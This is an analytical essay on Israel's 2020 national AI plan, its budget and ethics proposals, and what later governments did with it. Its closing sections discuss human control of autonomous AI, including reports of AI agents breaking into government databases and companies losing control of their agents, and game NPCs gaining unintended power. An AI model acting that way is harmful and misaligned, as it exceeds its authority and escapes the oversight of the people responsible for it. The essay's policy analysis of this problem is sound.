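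### The case for state money

Ben-Israel and Matania mainly argue that AI is an "infrastructure of infrastructures" and that a small country can coordinate quickly, which they say the cyber programme proves.

The phrase "infrastructure of infrastructures" means that AI will run inside hospitals, power grids, roads and weapons, so a country that is weak in AI will be weak in all of them. This is a good reason for the state to care about AI, but it doesn't fully justify public funding, because companies already had strong motives to build AI products. The case for public money is much stronger for shared computing, basic research and training, since a company that pays for these cannot keep all the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, a memorandum from the Tel Aviv security institute INSS, similarly called for a state policy so that market forces alone would not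 shape the field.

The claim about small countries has some merit. Ben-Israel and Matania could get senior people from most of the organisations that mattered to work together unpaid. But agreeing on recommendations is easier than carrying them out. Globes lists the Innovation Authority, two ministries, the Digital Israel office, the universities' budget committee and the Defence R&D Directorate among the bodies with a say in technology policy. The chairs cited the number of bodies as the reason for creating another to coordinate them. Israel's small size also had not prevented the long quarrel over civilian cyber defence.

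The case for the AI plan therefore depends mostly on the cyber programme. By 2019, according to Globes, Israel had 18 per cent of the world's investment in business research on cyber security and 10 per cent of the world's cyber exports. The whole programme had cost NIS 2.5 billion. Ben-Israel expected an AI programme to pay for itself in the same way.

Those shares are remarkable for a country with about a thousandth of the world's people, but they do not show how much the programme contributed. Israel had a cyber industry before 2011. The firewall company Check Point was founded in 1993, and army intelligence units had been training programmers for decades. Measuring the programme's effect would require Israel's shares from before it began and some idea of what would have happened without it.

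As a rough comparison, investment in Israeli AI companies rose from $305 million in 2011 to about $4 billion in 2019, before Israel had any national AI plan, according to Innovation Authority figures that Ben-Israel and colleagues cite. If there had been a plan in 2011, its supporters could have cited the same growth as proof that it worked.

The comparison is imperfect. AI investment was booming everywhere, so Israel's share of the world total would be a better measure than the dollar figure. Some of the AI companies sold cyber products and may have benefited from the cyber programme, and the government also supported high technology in other ways. The AI figures therefore show that an Israeli technology sector can grow very fast without its own programme, but not that the cyber programme achieved nothing. A better test would compare the companies and laboratories that the National Cyber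 Bureau funded with similar ones it turned down. The programme probably has its strongest claim to credit for the university centres, where public money led directly to the result.

Even if the cyber programme caused much of the growth, a similar programme might not do the same for AI. Israel entered cyber security early but, according to the draft plan, was slow to notice AI. It was also competing with some of the richest companies in the world for AI staff and computing power.

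### Ten billion shekels

Ben-Israel and Matania asked for NIS 2 billion a year for five years, or NIS 10 billion in all. Half of each year's money would be new, and half would come from the government's existing civilian research funds. The plan would therefore add NIS 5 billion to public spending, twice the cost of the entire cyber programme.

The government was spending about NIS 10 billion a year on civilian research and development, according to Globes. Moving NIS 1 billion of it to AI would take a tenth of the total from other subjects. Globes reports that the chairs judged that overtaking countries already active in AI would require 10 to 20 per cent of government research spending, or NIS 1–2 billion a year. They therefore based the request on a share of the budget rather than a list of costs. Industry sources did price one large item, computing hardware, at about NIS 500 million over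 five years without storage or communications, which would be only a twentieth of the final budget.

The forecast of what Israel would earn is shakier. Ben-Israel and Matania assumed that the world AI market would grow by $600–800 billion a year and that Israel could capture 5 per cent of the growth, or $30–40 billion. That was at least NIS 100 billion at the exchange rate of the time, more than fifty times the programme's yearly cost. If the market grew by that much every year and Israel kept taking its 5 per cent, after five years its AI companies would be selling $150–200 billion a year more than at the start, compared with an Israeli GDP of about $400 billion in 2020.

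The trouble probably comes from the market figure, for which they cite an estimate of "business value" by the research company Gartner. Research companies use the term for all the value a technology creates for its users, including hours of work saved, as Globes explains about a similar estimate by McKinsey. Suppose an insurer pays an Israeli company $1 million for software that saves it $10 million in staff time. The business value is about $10 million, but the Israeli company has sold only $1 million of software.

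If sales were a tenth of business value, as in this invented example, 5 per cent of the growth would be $3–4 billion a year, still several times the programme's cost. But in 2019 Ben-Israel had argued that even 1 per cent of the world market would bring a huge return. At 1 per cent, sales would be $600–800 million, or roughly NIS 2–2.7 billion, which is little more than the programme's yearly cost, and some of those sales would have happened without it. Better hospitals or a stronger army might still have made the plan worth the money, but the revenue forecast is not a good reason to believe it was.

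### The dispute over a new administration

The volunteers disagreed about who should run the programme. The draft proposed a coordinating agency inside a ministry, modelled on the National Cyber Directorate. Most members of the team that dealt with government opposed a new administration. Ben-Israel and Matania overruled them and warned that spending the money without such an agency might be futile.

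Their worry was reasonable, because if half a dozen bodies each receive part of a budget, each will tend to fund what it already does, and nobody will be responsible for something they all need, such as a national computing cloud. The cyber programme had a single head who reported to the prime minister, and Matania had held that job and knew how much this arrangement helped.

There is also a good case for the government team's position. A new administration needs staff, a legal basis and a budget before it can act, and the ministries it is supposed to coordinate may treat it as a rival. In its early years, the National Cyber Bureau needed Netanyahu's backing in its disputes with other agencies, and an AI administration without that backing could have become just one more government office. The two chairs had also built their reputations on an agency of this kind, so they were well informed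 about the question but hardly neutral.

Ben-Israel and Matania's warning that the money might achieve nothing without the administration was also politically risky. It tied the popular part of the plan to the part their own government team liked least, so a finance minister who didn't want a new agency could now quote the plan's chairs as a reason not to spend.

### What "secured" covers

The plan's title refers to security, by which its experts largely meant protection against attackers. According to Ben-Israel and colleagues' summary, the cyber team described two new threats. Attackers could tamper with an AI system so that it makes false or biased decisions, or use AI to carry out more sophisticated attacks. The team also asked whether anyone could certify an AI system as secure and reliable, but left the question open.

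Ben-Israel and Matania recognised that a system can also do harm when no one has attacked it, and warned that algorithms which alter themselves reduce human control. They proposed defining forbidden behaviours, building the limits into the systems and teaching ethics to the people who work with them. They feared that too much regulation would stifle innovation, so they wanted only as much as was needed to maintain adequate ethical standards, in proportion to the risk. Beyond that, they wanted developers to regulate themselves.

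The ethics team, led by Karine Nahon, compared four ways of regulating AI and was frank about the defects of each.

| Kind of regulation | Where the team would use it | A weakness the team admits |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated laws | Medium and high risk | Enforcement comes only after the harm |
| Court rulings under existing law | Medium risk, where the technology's direction is unclear | Courts catch mainly the obvious harms |
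| Professional standards | Medium and low risk | They need the law to make them binding |
| Self-regulation | Low risk, and high risk where technology outpaces the law | No reliable means of enforcement |

The last row is the most troubling because the team would rely on self-regulation for some of the most dangerous uses of AI, those that change too quickly for legislators, while admitting that nobody can reliably enforce it. The team also noted that self-regulation favours strong players. A voluntary rule may be better than none while parliament is still drafting, but a developer under commercial pressure has the most to gain from ignoring it in these fast-moving areas.

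### Six principles and a risk tool

The ethics team proposed six principles: fairness, accountability, human rights, cyber and information security, safety, and a competitive market. Accountability covers openness about how a system reaches decisions, the ability to explain them, and a clear division of responsibility. Human rights covers bodily integrity, privacy, personal autonomy, and civil and political rights. Ben-Israel and colleagues point out that few other statements of AI ethics include competition. The team reasoned that companies with huge databases can shut newcomers out of the market, and that economic power on this scale can turn into political power.

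The principles can conflict. If members of a minority withhold their data to protect their privacy, a system will learn less about them and may treat them less fairly. The team also saw that when AI replaces a doctor's or a lawyer's discretion, engineers end up making the moral choices.

To help developers notice such problems, the team designed a tool with two stages. The first is a set of seven questions about the product:

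- How badly could it harm an individual?
- How much could it influence what people think?
- How much damage could it do to the public?
- Does it affect who gets public resources?
- Is the development team diverse enough?
- How much damage would misuse or loss of control cause?
- Is there a quick way to detect ethical failures that nobody predicted?

In the second stage the developer fills in a grid of ethical values against eight stages of development, from defining the business need to effects on society after launch. In each cell the developer lists past cases in which a problem with that value arose at that stage. One case makes a cell low frequency, two make it medium, and three or more make it high. The team's sample grid uses ten real cases, including an Amazon recruitment program that discriminated against women and a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks.

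One of the ten cases shows how the tool might help. In the 1990s several research centres built a system to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. The system learned from past records that pneumonia was not especially risky for people with asthma, but those patients had survived because doctors had given them intensive care early. If hospitals had relied on the system and sent them home, some could have died. The developers found the error shortly before launch.

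A company building a similar system today would see from the first stage that mistakes could kill patients and that the product affects who gets a hospital bed. The sample grid lists the pneumonia case under safety at seven of the eight stages, which should prompt the company to ask early whether good outcomes in its data reflect mild illness or good treatment. A small company could follow this useful advice without hiring an ethicist.

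The grid is a weaker guide to rare disasters. It records how often something went wrong in the cases each company chose, and the team acknowledges that it does not show how severe the harm was. Three embarrassing chatbots would make a cell red, while a single fatal accident would leave it beige. Kinds of failure that have never happened do not appear. A careless company could also leave out cases that reflect badly on its product.

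Two of the ten cases concern control more directly. In the video game *Elite Dangerous*, the developers loosened the restrictions on computer-controlled players, which then found a way to accumulate weapons that human players could not match. In Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after engineers had made its software less sensitive to obstacles, and the human driver was not alert enough to intervene. The sample grid lists both cases under safety only from the distribution stage onwards, although both problems began with an earlier decision by the developers.

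The tool's question about loss of control covers how much damage would follow, but not how likely the loss is or how anyone would regain control. The plan's prohibitions have a similar gap. A developer can prohibit a behaviour, but a system that learns may still show it, and one that alters itself may start showing it later. The ethics team said that the complexity of AI systems makes their behaviour hard to predict and check in advance. The team's regulatory guidelines do call for test environments and "control perimeters" before an organisation deploys AI, and for supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes. These could catch some failures early. But neither the plan's safety passages nor the report to CAHAI explains how to check that a prohibition still holds after a system has changed, who outside the company may inspect it, or who has the authority and the technical means to shut it down.

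## What Israeli governments did with the AI plan

No Israeli government discussed the plan that Netanyahu had commissioned. Ben-Israel and Matania gave him a draft in May 2019, and the head of the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, received the final draft that December. The council had appointed the two chairs and was supposed to bring their conclusions to the government. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it did not do so even after every ministry received the published plan in September 2020. By then a second committee was working on the same subject.

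### The Berry committee and the National AI Program

The second committee came from TELEM, a voluntary forum in which public bodies pool money for large research infrastructure. Its members are the Innovation Authority, the universities' budget committee, the Finance and Innovation ministries and the Defence R&D Directorate. In February 2020 TELEM's chairman asked Orna Berry, a former government chief scientist and Google executive, whether the state needed to speed up the development of AI.

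Berry's committee answered yes in December 2020 and recommended spending NIS 5.26 billion over five years. According to the Telem Forum, about NIS 1.9 billion would go to shared computing, and universities, industry and defence would each get roughly NIS 1.1 billion. The committee also wanted scholarships for about 1,000 research students, language tools for Hebrew and Arabic, and a single regulator responsible for researchers' access to government data. It drew on the computing work of Ben-Israel and Matania's volunteers and similarly concluded that Israel was strong in research and business but weak in infrastructure and government strategy. The main difference was that Berry's committee called for some kind of managing body but left its form for later, whereas Ben-Israel and Matania had insisted on a new administration.

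Israel had no approved state budget at the time, so the committee and the Finance Ministry agreed on a smaller "first pulse" covering supercomputing, language processing and part of the university programme. Naftali Bennett's government approved it in Decision 212 of August 2021 and allocated about NIS 550 million for 2021 to 2023. In February 2023 Netanyahu's new government added up to NIS 500 million for a second phase, which now runs until 2027. Together, the two sums make up the National AI Program's budget of about NIS 1 billion.

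Decision 212 also made the innovation minister responsible for AI policy on regulation, data, ethics and adoption by civilian ministries (Government of Israel, *Government Resolution No. 212*, 2023, in English). The minister, Orit Farkash-HaCohen, launched a broader national programme in July 2022. The ministry published it in January 2023, just after the government changed, but then did not carry it out.

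The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the TELEM programme as it stood in April 2025. The programme includes several ideas from the 2020 plan, though Berry's committee and others had also proposed many of them.

| Proposal in the 2020 AI plan | What became of it in the National AI Program |
|---|---|
| NIS 10 billion over five years | About NIS 1 billion for 2021–2027 |
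| A new administration to run the programme | Not adopted; TELEM's members shared the work |
| National supercomputer | Kept, but smaller and late |
| More researchers and students | Kept on a small scale |
| Access to public data, regulatory sandboxes, light regulation | Kept |
| AI and data skills in schools | Absent from both funded phases |
| National projects in health, transport and farming | Replaced by a general call for ministries to prepare |
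| National security project | Outside the programme, which leaves defence to other bodies |

The surviving parts of the AI plan were mostly research infrastructure, which TELEM existed to fund. The proposals that required the education, health or transport ministries to change how they worked did not survive as funded projects.

### The 2024 audit

From June 2023 to March 2024, the State Comptroller's staff examined Israel's preparations for AI. They looked at the country's international rankings, how the government made its AI strategy, and whether the Innovation, Defence and Finance ministries, the Innovation Authority, the universities' budget committee and the National Security Council had done what they were supposed to do. Their report came out in November 2024.

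The government approved a budget of about NIS 1 billion, which was a fifth of what Berry's committee had recommended and a tenth of the NIS 10 billion that Ben-Israel and Matania had recommended. Half of that larger sum was to come from existing research funds, so the government approved about a fifth of the new money they had asked for.

The agencies had trouble spending even that. By the end of 2023 they had signed contracts for NIS 220 million of the first NIS 550 million, or 40 per cent, and contracts worth tens of millions of shekels had yet to be carried out. They had committed NIS 138 million of the NIS 180 million for language processing, but only NIS 34 million of the NIS 62 million for training people. The smallest share committed was for supercomputing, NIS 30 million of NIS 270 million. The universities' budget committee awarded about 50 scholarships in three years, while Berry's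 committee had wanted 1,000. The Defence R&D Directorate signed its NIS 37 million contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on 31 December 2023, the last day of the first phase.

The State Comptroller of Israel blamed much of this on the lack of a body with overall responsibility. TELEM's administrative structure was voluntary and had no authority over budgets. This supports Ben-Israel and Matania's warning that money without a strong administration might achieve little, though it doesn't prove that the administration they proposed would have done better.

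The best-known findings in the State Comptroller of Israel's *National preparedness in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024) are Israel's declines in two rankings. Israel fell from 5th to 9th place in British news company Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which measures investment, innovation and use, and from 20th to 30th in the consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. The Comptroller attributed the decline partly to the government's slow and incomplete programme, but noted that Israel was still in the top third overall.

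Whether Israel fell in the Tortoise index depends on the starting year. The audit describes a fall between 2019 and 2024, but the Telem Forum put Israel 12th of 54 countries in 2019 and 5th of 62 in 2020. In 2024 Israel ranked lower than in 2020 but higher than in 2019, and the index had grown to 83 countries. Spending is a firmer basis for judging the programme, since the agencies had clearly failed to buy most of the computing power the government had approved.

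### The Nagel Committee

In 2025 Netanyahu asked Jacob Nagel, a former head of the National Security Council, to design an AI body for the Prime Minister's Office. In August the Nagel Committee went well beyond that, proposing to spend NIS 25 billion over five years, including about NIS 18 billion for a state-owned supercomputer with some 60,000 processors. It also proposed a national language model, money to recruit researchers from abroad, and an AI headquarters with 25 staff. The goal, as in the 2020 plan, was to put Israel among the world's top five countries in AI.

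All the growth in the planned budget since 2020 was in hardware. Ben-Israel and Matania had expected their supercomputer to cost about NIS 1 billion over five years, which left NIS 9 billion for everything else, compared with NIS 7 billion in Nagel's plan.

Critics objected to how the committee had worked. Its members were mostly former army and intelligence officers, plus two computer science professors. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* noted that it had no economists, industry representatives or government officials, and that the Finance Ministry had not worked on how to fund the plan. People familiar with the committee replied that its job was to think freely before a more orderly process began. That is a weak defence of a request for NIS 25 billion, though it would be a fair one for a list of ideas. CTech's *60,000 GPUs and global talent* found that the report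 had no cost-benefit analysis and did not clearly explain how the new headquarters would work, which was the question Netanyahu had asked.

Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin made a more detailed criticism in INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, arguing that the committee was chasing status symbols. The Tortoise index does not adjust for population, so a small country has to spend far more than its share just to keep its place. Sobelman and Genkin also traced the whole of Israel's 2024 recovery in the Oxford index to an error by Oxford Insights, which had mistaken a paper on AI principles by two Israeli ministries for an official national policy. More government databases or better public services would hardly have changed Israel's position.

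Sobelman and Genkin objected to the state owning and running a single huge machine when the private sector builds most large models and the cost of competitive hardware doubles every nine months. They did not think 60,000 processors were too many, and INSS had itself called for a supercomputer with at least 40,000. They preferred a research centre run by the universities, vouchers for computing time, a modest government centre for sensitive data, and private data centres inside Israel. Theirs is the stronger argument, because state agencies had needed years to buy much less computing power.

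### The AI directorate

The government created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office in September 2025, with NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026, as Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025) reported. In October the office appointed Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general who had commanded the army's visual intelligence unit, without a competition. The Civil Service Commission cited urgency and the job's security status. The government's decision also took AI policy away from the Innovation Ministry, reversing Decision 212, according to CTech's *Netanyahu’s office takes direct control of Israel’s AI policy*.

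Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* noted that the government had promised to approve a multi-year plan within 120 days. It approved a preliminary work plan only in May 2026 and a national programme on 16 June. The June resolution set a goal of 100,000 processors for the country and called for a quantum computer, a national AI institute, and more training at every level, according to Israel National News. Netanyahu and Askal launched the programme publicly on 10 August, and Askal presented the details two days later.

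The directorate's plans were much smaller than the launch had suggested. Pupils in the eighth and ninth grades would get 30 hours of AI lessons a year. The directorate would try to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, of whom three had so far agreed. It would publish a statement of intent for a "physical AI city" with a hospital and a school, and invite bids for a quantum computer without giving a budget. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* pointed out that the directorate had not decided where to put a supercomputer or who should build an Israeli language model. The directorate also had no solution to the electricity regulator's four-month freeze on connecting new data centres. A senior industry source called the plan "a drop in the ocean".

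The state does not expect to buy most of the 100,000 processors it has set as a goal. At the price Globes gives for Nvidia's newest model, they would cost $13.5 billion, or about NIS 45 billion at the September 2025 exchange rate. The work plan approved in May promised universities and the public sector access to 5,000 processors a year for six years, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. Globes reports that finance officials and the directorate would settle for buying 3,000 to 6,000 more and encouraging private companies to buy the rest. Sobelman and Genkin had recommended a similar approach, but the government also plans to put its own machine abroad, which fits badly with the aim of technological independence.

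In their final report, Ben-Israel and Matania had proposed an administration in the same office to coordinate ministries, manage the programme's money and advise the government. The new directorate has a similar role, and its head reports directly to the prime minister, as Matania did. Its control of the money is less certain. The administration proposed in 2020 would have managed NIS 2 billion a year for five years. Globes gives the directorate's 2026 budget as NIS 3 billion, but this includes money first approved for the universities, and the Finance Ministry has cut back a planned increase in funding for processors. The directorate has published no breakdown and has no guaranteed budget for later years.

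The directorate also has rivals in TELEM, which still has a say in buying processors, and the Innovation Authority, which has its own quantum programme and call for proposals to build a quantum computer. With a staff of 20, the directorate will mostly coordinate private projects and remove red tape, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI*. Officials who opposed a new administration in 2019 predicted that it would clash with existing agencies, and the quarrel over quantum computing is an early sign that they may have been right.

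On 9 November Askal told Tel Aviv University's AI Week that Israel needed 2 gigawatts of power for AI, as well as processors and its own foundation model, a large general-purpose system that can be used to build other products. The government also launched the institute promised in June. It is to choose 10 to 14 practical problems a year, such as fourth-grade mathematics or traffic on Highway 6, and have solutions to five of the first ten in use within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). Health and transport, the subjects of two national projects in the 2020 plan, have therefore returned on a smaller scale. This target would at least measure whether the programme had helped anyone, which a place in the rankings would not.

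### Why no government adopted the 2020 plan

Ben-Israel and Matania presented their draft between two elections in 2019. Ben-Israel later recalled that Netanyahu asked them to wait a month, until he had won and could attach a budget. Netanyahu did not win outright, more elections followed, and the country went without a new state budget. This timing explains the delay well, but not why Bennett's government chose a version of Berry's plan, or why Netanyahu extended that programme in 2023 instead of reviving the plan he had commissioned.

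Resistance from ministries explains that choice better. Members of the initiative's own steering committee from the Innovation Authority, the Council for Higher Education and the Finance Ministry's budget department objected to the proposed administration. They said nobody had shown why the state needed to intervene in this way, and one opponent argued that TELEM already did the job. TELEM appointed Berry two months after the National Security Council received the final draft, so the rival committee probably resulted from the resistance rather than being a separate cause. It gave the objecting agencies a plan that left their powers unchanged and divided much of the money among the fields they already funded.

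The resistance had reasons beyond self-interest. The 2020 plan's revenue forecast was weak, and finance officials had good reason to question a request for NIS 10 billion. But a cheaper plan without a new agency also ran into difficulty. Berry's committee got a fifth of its budget, and TELEM's members struggled to spend it.

One scholarly argument is that Israel avoids a single AI strategy on purpose. On this view, Israeli politics has always treated the future as unpredictable and valued improvisation, so governments prefer a loose programme that they can change quickly. Ben-Israel gave this argument some support at AI Week in 2022, where he spoke alongside Berry. He said that Israel had done very well without a written defence strategy, and that being less orderly made it more agile in new technologies. Matania took nearly the opposite view that year when he criticised Israel's security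 documents.

Ben-Israel's remark is odd coming from a man who had spent two years on a national AI strategy, and he made it after the government had ignored the result. His argument also fits the facts poorly. Netanyahu asked for a national AI plan at least three times, which suggests he wanted one. The looser programme was not agile either, since its members took three years to commit 11 per cent of the supercomputing money. A habit of improvising may help explain why dropping the plan did so little political damage. Opposition from the agencies that would have lost power better explains why this plan was dropped, and the elections gave those agencies time to prepare an alternative.

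### The Cyber Directorate's warning about control

The 2020 plan had covered human control of AI only briefly. In October 2026 Yossi Karadi, head of the National Cyber Directorate, addressed it in a strategy document he sent to national leaders and heads of cyber defence agencies around the world. His main concern was how much authority people hand over to AI systems, especially those that defend computer networks. The Israeli technology site People and Computers (2026) described the document more broadly in a headline, as a warning that "we are on the way to losing control of AI".

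He wrote that as attacks become faster and more automated, defences will have to make decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. The Hebrew news site Arutz 7 (2026) reported that he was writing after incidents in which AI agents broke into government databases and companies lost control of their agents. The more independent a system is, the harder it is to understand its decisions, stop it in time, or say who is responsible for a mistake.

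Karadi gave the example of a defence system that detects an attack through a flaw nobody has yet fixed. The system has seconds to decide whether to stop the attack by cutting off part of the network. A wrong decision may shut down a power grid or a hospital.

He asked governments to set limits on autonomy now, by sorting the actions of AI systems into four levels:

- actions that people can delegate completely
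- actions that a system may take only within limits set in advance
- decisions that need a person's approval
- actions with irreversible national consequences, which no autonomous system may ever take

He also asked them to decide where to speed up the use of AI and where relying on outside suppliers would endanger the country.

His own example shows how hard the sorting will be. If a person must approve cutting off a hospital's network, the approval may come too late to stop the attack. If the system may act alone within limits, officials have to decide which hospitals it may disconnect and for how long. Making them decide this before an emergency is probably the most useful part of the proposal.

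The levels also work only if a system stays within its assigned level. Kirill Gelfand raised this problem in the title of a commentary for People and Computers (2026), asking who will notice when a machine exceeds its authority. The same problem applied to the behaviours that the 2020 plan forbade.

The warning came from Karadi. Matania had left the agency almost nine years earlier, and there is no evidence that he or Ben-Israel helped write the warning or has endorsed it.
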